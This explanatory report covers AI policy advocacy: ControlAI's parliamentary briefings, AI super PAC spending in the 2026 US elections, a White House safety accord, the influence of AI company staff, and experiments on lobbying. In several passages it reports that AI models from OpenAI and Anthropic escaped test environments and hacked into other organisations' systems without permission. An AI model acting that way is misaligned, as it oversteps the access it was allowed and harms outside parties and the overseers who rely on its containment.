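ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, has focused on meeting politicians one at a time. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, one of its advisers, Leticia García Martínez, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By the end of 2025, the group had counted more than 150 briefings, and over 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its campaign for binding regulation.

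That is a very short ramp-up time for one adviser. A new civil servant would probably not meet 70 parliamentarians in a whole career. But ControlAI did not get the law it wanted. The government had promised in July 2024, before most of these meetings, to legislate on the most powerful models, and by the end of 2025 it still hadn't introduced a bill.

British ministers control most of Parliament's timetable, so a hundred sympathetic backbenchers and peers can ask awkward questions but cannot pass legislation. Politicians also risk very little by adding their names to a statement. For now, the number of supporters mostly measures ControlAI's access to politicians. Its work may still prove worthwhile if an accident or a new prime minister creates an opportunity to change policy, because many parliamentarians will already know the arguments.

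### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI groups played almost no part in American campaign finance before 2026. In that year's congressional elections, their super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

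A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to counter it and campaigns for stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic doesn't allow the nonprofit to spend the company's money on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.

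The two networks disagree less than their adverts suggest. Both accept some regulation, and both want to protect children online. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office calls preemption one of their biggest differences, but says they aren't complete opposites even on that.

Their main battle was over Bores, whom Leading the Future had named as its first target in November 2025, while the RAISE Act was still on Hochul's desk. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The race became the most expensive House primary of the cycle. On 23 June 2026 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

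Bores, a sponsor of AI regulation, will stay out of Congress for now, as the pro-industry network Leading the Future wanted, but the winner also supports AI regulation. The network's money may not have made the difference, since Bores's supporters outspent it by nearly two to one. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, noticed that the network didn't celebrate the result. He told Axios he thought it knew it hadn't caused the defeat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

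The adverts often didn't mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Leading the Future group spent about $372,000 in a Texas primary promoting Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior", with no explicit reference to AI. Gober won the nomination. A network can gain a grateful member of Congress this way, but the result doesn't show what voters think of AI policy.

The networks' larger bets in competitive races did badly in November. The table gives each side's spending, as reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026).

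| Race | Pro-industry spending | Pro-regulation spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (primary) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
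| Colorado 8th | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (primary) | Marques lost |

Most observers concluded that spending by pro-AI super PACs had failed. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that the super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centre construction. On the day of the midterms, voters also decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and, by Stan's count, rejected the data centres in 40.

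That verdict needs some qualification. White lists nine competitive races that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost. AI groups had spent money in six of them, always on a Republican, and those candidates might have lost anyway in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, which White describes as a way to buy or reward loyalty while improving the group's win rate. If the strategy works, it will show in how the winners of those seats vote from January 2027.

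The network also still has just over $20 million. Its threats are probably less frightening than they were before November, but a state legislator considering an AI bill in 2027 would be taking a risk by ignoring them.

### Do campaigns create their own opposition?

Some people who want AI regulation worry that campaigning for it in public makes it harder to get. Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the Senate removed the ban on state laws, and Public First launched in response. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores warned the attacks on him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. If the issue becomes partisan, policy could change with every new majority.

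There are early signs of this. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the scores on AI as a whole were largely mixed across the parties (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

Campaigning can also make it harder to work in government later. 80,000 Hours warns that people in policy may lose options if they become too closely associated with one party or set of issues. For example, someone who spends 2027 attacking a senator's record on AI is unlikely to get a job with that senator in 2028.

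Defenders of public campaigns answer that the opposition would have come anyway. Technology companies lobbied hard against SB 1047 in 2024, a year before either network existed, and would presumably have fought any bill that cost them money. Counter-spending can also backfire. Bores said the money spent on his race had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

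They can also point to Republicans who have resisted the industry without obvious political harm. Early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. He made an issue of AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won.

The reply is more convincing about money than about partisanship. Wealthy companies had strong reasons to enter politics whatever the safety groups did, but Fiefia is only one state legislator, and the parties already differ widely over data centres. The groups' record also doesn't favour quiet work alone. SB 53 passed after Wiener negotiated patiently with the governor and the companies, but those negotiations happened because of the very public fight over SB 1047.

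The same objection applies to groups that oppose regulation. Leading the Future's money gave Public First a reason to exist and helped make Bores nationally known. In the general election, the AI industry spent most heavily in South Carolina. That spending let Annie Andrews campaign against "Data Center Darline", and Andrews won by more than four points.

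## How much influence do people at AI companies have?

The AI industry's campaign spending had poor results in the competitive races of November 2026, but five weeks before the vote its executives had helped write the safety agreement that President Trump signed. No one else working outside government has such quick access. Executives have had much less success when asking for binding rules. Their employees mostly influence policy details or the company itself.

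How someone at an AI company influences policy depends on their job. Executives can talk to a president or a governor directly and commit the company on the spot. Policy staff draft the company's positions, brief officials and give them information about models that isn't available outside the company. Researchers and engineers can sign letters, resign or talk to journalists, usually without the company's permission.

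### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the pledge to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, and they discussed it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, used Gold's and Politico's reporting to describe what happened next. Zuckerberg talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, then circulated a draft. Huang gathered support for it, and two of Politico's sources said that he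 and administration officials helped shape the text. The executives agreed to it at a White House lunch.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed President Biden's voluntary AI commitments in 2023, so they don't object to such promises in principle.

The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training or deploying frontier models should set up:

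1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking into other systems and to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties or timetable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says that laws might eventually make sense.

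Congress has been far slower. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson recalled that a House task force had spent almost a year on AI in 2024. He said much of what Congress produced that year was already obsolete.

But the process took longer than counting from the dinner suggests. Johnson said he had been urging a meeting for weeks, and Zuckerberg had been running his company for 22 years. The administration was also under pressure to respond because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was already open when Zuckerberg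 arrived with a proposal.

The accord was reached quickly, partly because it was weak. Six rivals and a president who has resisted new AI rules had to accept every line. Zuckerberg described it as a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Its demands for internal controls and outside auditors were already in state and federal draft rules, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

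AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises to the government. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the promises they made under Biden. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the public can't tell which ones.

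People's opinions of the accord largely follow their opinions of regulation. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Wheeler objected that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

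Even a supporter of self-regulation might worry about the auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the auditing firm A-LIGN argued that the accord needs rules for auditors, so that careless ones can't undercut careful ones. He has a business interest in this, but a company that picks and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one.

For someone who wants light regulation, the accord was a considerable success. It gave the White House an answer to public concern five weeks before an election without imposing new legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as having achieved its goal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start".

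### Requests for binding limits

On 28 July, two months before the accord, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The government has not taken up the request. Axios reported that the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents in September. However, the two governments had many reasons for doing so besides the letter. On the day of the agreement, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology.

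The letter may have had more effect inside the companies. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Competing chief executives rarely agree with 1,100 of their industry's employees that the work should go more slowly. However, they had just watched AI models break into other organisations' computers, which might have persuaded them without the letter.

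Amodei turned the idea into proposed legislation in November, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He wants frontier companies to carry out mandatory risk assessments, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. He opposes a general pause, but the government could block risky training under his proposal. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, so the wait would last between half and five-sixths of a doubling period.

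Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Congress hasn't enacted any of the plan, though it could hardly have done so within a month.

On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, though he offered to work with OpenAI on it.

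The administration had not acted on OpenAI's proposal by 5 December, five days after OpenAI made it. The companies could in principle start without a new law, but they might still need the government's help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they make.

Even chief executives have found it much easier to get the government to accept a voluntary promise than to impose a rule. Amodei could sit with the president and sign the president's document, but Basu still called him a "MAGA bogeyman".

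### What a policy employee can change

Most people who join an AI company to influence policy will never meet the president, but they can affect the wording of a bill. In July 2024, Anthropic's state and local policy lead wrote to the California Assembly about SB 1047, asking legislators to drop the proposed regulator and limit the state's power to sue companies before any harm had occurred. Senator Wiener made both changes about three weeks later, and his office credited Anthropic.

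Few think tank analysts get a result like that in three weeks. But the letter set out Anthropic's position, whatever its author privately thought, and Anthropic would probably have sent much the same letter if the policy lead had wanted a tougher bill. Wiener also had an unusual reason to listen, because support from a leading AI company would have helped him answer the rest of the industry.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe shows how far a company's aims can differ from its public image. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 shouldn't automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. TIME, which obtained the paper in June 2023, reported that the version Parliament approved that month no longer contained wording that OpenAI had opposed. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the change can't be credited to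 OpenAI alone. Altman had publicly called for AI regulation in spring 2023, and anyone who joined OpenAI's policy team because of those speeches might have found that the work wasn't what they expected.

A policy employee has the most influence where executives haven't made up their minds or don't much care. They may be able to choose which threshold or deadline the company suggests, or which technical facts an official hears first. They can also try to persuade the executives, who are easier to reach from inside the company than from a think tank.

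Employees can also influence the law by writing their company's own safety rules. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and other companies adopted similar ones. Two years later, SB 53 required large developers to publish plans of this kind. The employees who wrote the early policies had in effect written a first draft of part of a state law, though their employers could have dropped the policies until the law required them.

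These jobs are hard to get. Miles Brundage (2024), who managed a policy research team at OpenAI when he wrote his career advice in April of that year, said he had only an impression that the field had too few senior researchers and too many applicants for each junior post. His own team included people trained in law, political science and computer science, among other subjects, and he gave a lot of weight to what applicants had written.

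A policy employee may have little influence even in a job that looks powerful, because the company would otherwise hire someone else to write to the Assembly with the same instructions. Employees make more difference when they notice a problem that a replacement would have missed, or persuade executives to accept a position they would otherwise have rejected.

### What companies know first

In his advice, Brundage said that working in industry or government gives people early information, which helps them time policy papers. A paper can come too early, when it is too abstract to use, or too late, after the decision. He thought a paper published in February could be less useful than the same paper in January. People at a company can see sooner which problems the next model will raise. He wrote that people in government know more about which policies are feasible and likely.

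The incidents of 2026 show how much this advantage matters. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents too. These disclosures came before the accord's promise about hacking. An analyst outside the companies could have warned about such behaviour in general, but would have had to get the facts from the companies or their victims.

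Employees may know about a danger early and still be unable to do much about it. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Officials would presumably have liked to hear those warnings at the time, but employees owe their companies confidentiality, and whistleblower laws cover only some disclosures. SB 53's protections, for example, mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and don't help an engineer who thinks the company is lobbying for the wrong bill.

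Employees have more power over their employer than over the government. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Within about two months, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

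This kind of pressure works because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find other jobs. A policy analyst who threatens to resign has less leverage. The pressure works best when the employer can grant the request. Google could end its contract, but none of the companies whose staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" can negotiate an international agreement for the United States.

### Why Miles Brundage left OpenAI

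Brundage described the drawbacks of company work six months before he left. People in industry usually have less choice of subject than academics, he wrote, because their job is to help the company make better decisions. They also find it harder to publish, since readers may take a paper as the company's official position. Others may see them as "informed, but not neutral".

He announced his departure in October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI. His reasons were much the same. He wanted to work on problems that affected the whole industry and to publish more freely, and he thought it was hard to be impartial about a company while working there. He also felt he had done much of what he had joined to do. He said that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier company, nor the world was ready for AGI. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it fully supported his decision and that independent research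 would let him have a wider impact.

In March 2025, Brundage used his new freedom to publicly accuse OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, an early model that he had helped the company release in stages as a precaution. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent safety audits of frontier AI companies but doesn't carry them out itself. Fortune reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from current and former employees of AI companies.

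Eight months later, six of those companies promised in the accord to use outside auditors. On the published evidence, Brundage can't claim much of the credit. Accounts of the drafting name Zuckerberg, Huang and administration officials, and legislators had also been proposing audits. But he had been arguing for audits since at least 2020, when he was lead author of a paper recommending work on third-party audits of AI. He is now in a good position to say what a serious audit would involve, which the accord left open.

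His old colleague Daniel Kokotajlo took a greater risk. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, believing he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such terms the next month, after Vox reported on them, and he kept the shares. About 13 months after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, on which Kokotajlo was lead author.

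Both men reached a larger audience after they left, but people listened largely because they had worked at OpenAI. They could also afford to go without a company salary. A junior employee who resigns after a year will have less to tell officials and may be out of work. Even well-known people lose something by leaving, because their inside knowledge becomes dated quickly. Anyone who left in October 2024 has missed the private discussions about every model their company has built since.

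### Do officials trust the companies?

Officials have good reason to be suspicious of a company's explanation of its own product. A developer may exaggerate a danger to make its models sound powerful, or play one down to avoid a rule. It may also favour rules that its rivals would find harder to follow. In October 2025, long before Amodei's latest plan, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

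Amodei replied that Anthropic had no interest in harming start-ups and had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties. The reply is fair, since SB 53's strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic. But a rule can help an established company in other ways, such as by making it look more trustworthy to customers than its rivals.

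Some of the doubts come from inside the companies. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to WIRED, he had told colleagues that the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should still discuss hard subjects. But he wrote that because the company was putting AI into the world, it also had to take responsibility for the outcomes and not just publish research about them.

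Companies also argue, often correctly, that officials would write worse rules without them. Someone who has never watched a model attempt a cyberattack will struggle to write a sensible test for one, and government salaries make it hard to hire people who have. Officials can reduce the risk of bias by asking several companies the same question and by testing models themselves, as CAISI does. They can also give more weight to advice that would cost the company money. Amodei's proposed wait would delay Anthropic's next model, which is some evidence that he means it, though it would also delay his competitors.

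## What have studies of lobbying, staff and evidence measured?

Officials might have done much the same on the chip controls, SB 53 and the White House accord without the outsiders who claim some of the credit. Researchers can reduce this kind of uncertainty by randomly choosing which officials hear from a lobbyist or see a piece of research, then comparing them with the others. They have done this with state legislators, congressional offices and mayors. The results give little reason to expect a good briefing to win a legislator's support. Limited evidence suggests that the same briefing works better when it comes from the legislature's own staff.

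No study has randomly assigned people to work inside government or outside it, so none directly measures which route achieves more. Comparing people who chose their own jobs wouldn't settle the question, because someone who gets a job with a senator may have been better connected to begin with.

The studies also measure different outcomes. A legislator can open an outsider's email out of curiosity, send a junior aide to a meeting out of politeness, and still vote against the outsider's position. Even a persuaded legislator has only one vote. An outsider could therefore double the number of emails that legislators open without changing the law.

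### Getting noticed

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), the largest experiment on AI policy, measured the attention of state legislative offices to emails from an AI think tank. Schiff and Schiff worked with the think tank to email more than 7,300 offices in late 2021. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information, or only a description of the think tank. They measured attention by recording who clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

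An article reposted by The Living Library reported that a story raised engagement by 30% compared with a plain description, and that expert information did about as well. The increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to an email with the plain description, 13 would have responded to one with the story. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reported that messages about economic competition and about ethical harm were equally engaging, whatever the legislator's party.

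This is useful to an outsider writing to strangers, but someone who already works in the office needs a good subject line less. A click also doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and an aide may have been the one who clicked.

Meetings are harder to get, and campaign donations help. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In summer 2013, the group asked 191 House offices, all of the same party, to meet some of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only 64 offices, chosen at random, that they were donors, and told the other 127 that they were constituents.

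Eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). The chance of getting any meeting was similar, at 48% and 43%, so being a donor mostly got the visitors a more senior person. The emails didn't say that the visitors had given money to that particular member.

Better access had no visible effect on the bill. Nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, the same proportion in each group, and Congress never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that the experiment provides little evidence about how donations affect legislation.

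### Changing a legislator's position

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists could persuade legislators, using four experiments with three lobbyists promoting real proposals in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran who had once interned at a Southern state's legislature met members of its lower house to explain bills on veterans' affairs. In the other three, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent research on education funding to legislators in a Northern state. The experiments measured how many legislators cosponsored the veterans' bills or tweeted in support of the education funding.

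| Experiment | No information | Information from a lobbyist | Information from a staffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, March 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Education funding, May 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | Not tested |
| Education funding, January 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Student aid, March 2018 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The lobbyists' information didn't increase support in any of the four. The results for education are weak evidence, because hardly any legislators tweeted about it whatever they received, and some may never have read the emails. The result for the veterans' advocate is stronger evidence, because he met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators in person and already knew many of them. After adjusting for differences between the bills, the researchers estimated that he lowered support by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, which makes an increase of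 more than about 3 points unlikely.

The veterans' experiment also comes closest to directly comparing an insider with an outsider. A nonpartisan staffer who worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to a different, randomly chosen group of legislators. Support among these legislators was 10 points higher than among those who received no briefing. But by chance, the staffer's bills included more of the popular ones. Adjusting for this cuts the effect to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 10 points.

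Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer. The adjusted figure is too imprecise to show this by itself, but an earlier result supports it. In Zelizer (2018), *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the same staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship of veterans' bills by about 5 percentage points, from a usual rate of nearly 10% of legislators per bill. Zelizer knew the setting well from working for a caucus in a Southern legislature for a couple of years, according to an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

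Even if the difference is real, it comes from comparing one staffer with one advocate. Legislators may have trusted the staffer because of his job, or just liked him more. He also already had a position in the legislature, so the result is weak evidence about a new aide nobody knows yet.

All four experiments began after the proposals' text was largely settled. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, as Anthropic did with SB 1047, when a sponsor is still choosing the wording. They may also do better by persuading one committee chair than by sending a research summary to 200 legislators.

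Other experiments suggest that relationships matter more than information. Camp and colleagues describe one in which phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, although calls from constituents may have helped. In another, taking a legislator's aide out to dinner to lobby them increased the legislator's public support for a budget item by 12 points, while lobbying the aide in the capitol building did not increase it.

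Researchers have to rely on statistics to study votes in Congress, and the main difficulty is that lobbyists tend to visit members who already agree with them. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) looked at environmental, health, immigration and trade policy and found that conservative groups were more likely to lobby members from conservative districts. Its model of how members vote accounts for this and still estimates a modest effect of lobbying. But the study had no record of meetings and used campaign contributions as a stand-in, so the effect of persuasion is hard to separate from the effect of donations.

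### How often does policy change?

Lobbyists mostly fail to change policy in any two-year period, even on issues where they spend a lot of money. The best evidence comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They picked organisations at random from federal lobbying records, with the most active more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the latest issue they were working on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

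| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

Policy had changed on 31% of the 98 issues after two years and on 41% after four, so most of the change came in the first half. A group that starts a campaign from nothing on a short timeline should expect worse odds than these, because on 67 of the issues somebody was already lobbying before the study began.

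In a review of the book, Yackee (2010) asked whether change on 40% of issues within four years might show that policy changes often, rather than that it is gridlocked. Those odds are good for a campaigner who can work on several issues, but poor for one who thinks a particular AI law has to pass by 2028. The odds are best for people who want to keep the law as it is, which helps explain why a coalition could stop the ban on state AI laws in weeks.

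Money was only weakly related to which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare the sides, and the side that gave more to campaigns won on 47%. This is partly because rich organisations often had rich opponents, and often had poor allies who won or lost with them. According to a summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

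However, money may matter more when time is short. A large advantage in resources over opponents raised the estimated chance of changing policy within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years, it made no measurable difference for the side that wanted change.

The position of the White House and its agencies mattered much more. The side defending existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, but 29% if it was. Challengers had a 24% chance of changing policy if the administration stayed out of it, but 6% if the administration opposed them.

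These estimates rest on few cases, since the administration actively opposed existing policy on only 12 issues and defended it on 18. Presidents may also prefer to join fights they expect to win, which would make them look more powerful than they are. Still, the gap is very large. It supports the inside argument's basic claim that people with formal power have the most influence, but it doesn't show that a junior official in the same administration has any influence.

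Baumgartner and colleagues also found that about 40% of the people and organisations campaigning on these issues were government officials. Many of these officials worked with outside groups and lobbied other officials, so outsiders weren't the only ones lobbying. Yackee suggested that officials' support might be better understood as a goal of lobbying than as a resource lobbyists start with. If so, an outside group achieves something when it wins over a committee chair, even if the law hasn't changed yet.

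### Do officials use evidence?

Many outsiders hope to influence policy by finding out what works, and mayors in Brazil responded to this kind of evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with 1,818 mayors at a convention in late 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came.

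Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders. About 32% of those in the control group were. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The keenest mayors would have been more likely to come, so the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, rather than mayors who came with mayors who didn't. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away.

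The invitation therefore raised adoption by only about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3), or one more municipality sending reminders for about every 25 mayors invited. With a standard error of 5.3 points, the effect of attending could be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points.

This result is still encouraging for outsiders, because 45 minutes of a mayor's time may have changed what the municipality did within two years. But Brazilian mayors have a lot of control over local policy, the letters are cheap, and nobody was lobbying against them. The mayors also heard about the research from an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

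American cities made much less use of evidence, even when it came from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in 30 cities, which tested small changes to letters and other messages to residents. According to a policy brief by DellaVigna and colleagues, 67 city departments ran these trials between 2015 and 2019. The cities later used the new messages in only 27% of cases.

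How well a message had worked in a trial made little difference to whether the city adopted it. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that the city still adopted a message 25% of the time when the trial suggested it had done worse than the alternative. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a message the city was already sending, because staff could then keep using the new version, whereas somebody had to remember to send a message created for the trial.

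Cost doesn't seem to be the reason, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They think the main cause is organisational inertia. They also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups expected the evidence to influence the cities more than it did.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Brazilian study looked at what happened when mayors heard about research that many of them hadn't known about. The American study tested whether stronger results led to more adoption in cities that already had their results. In both countries, officials mainly had to change a letter, which is a very easy policy change to make.

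This suggests that AI policy proposals have a better chance if they fit into something an agency already does. CAISI could add a question to its existing model tests more easily than the Commerce Department could set up a licensing office. Insiders have an advantage because they know which tests and forms exist and who is responsible for them. Outsiders can ask, but they may not know whom to approach.

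### What is an experienced staffer worth?

Studies of congressional staff mostly follow people's careers, because researchers can't assign staff to offices at random. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) studied senior staff who moved between members' offices. Members whose offices shared such staff voted more alike, and advanced more similar amounts of legislation, than would otherwise be expected.

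Staff may carry their views and working habits from office to office. But like-minded offices may also hire from each other, and statistical adjustments can't completely rule this out. The study also covers important staff, so it is not evidence that an intern or a legislative correspondent affects how a member votes.

Experienced staff seem to help members of Congress get bills passed. In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman (2020) used a score based on how far each member's bills progress from introduction to becoming law, with more weight given to important bills. Members with more experienced legislative staff tended to score higher. This may be partly because experienced staff prefer to work for members who are already effective.

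If experience is what matters, the finding supports staying in Congress more than joining it, because on short timelines newcomers will have very little experience by the time the decisions are made.

Another way to measure the value of an inside job is to study former staff who become lobbyists. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. The revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by an average of 24% when that senator left office, and the drop lasted. Revenue also fell when senators left unexpectedly, so the drop probably wasn't just due to lobbyists winding down as a retirement approached.

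When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost about a quarter of their revenue, although they knew as much about policy as before. Clients must therefore have been paying partly for access to the senator. But the lobbyists kept the other three-quarters, so most of what they sold didn't depend on their former boss being in office.

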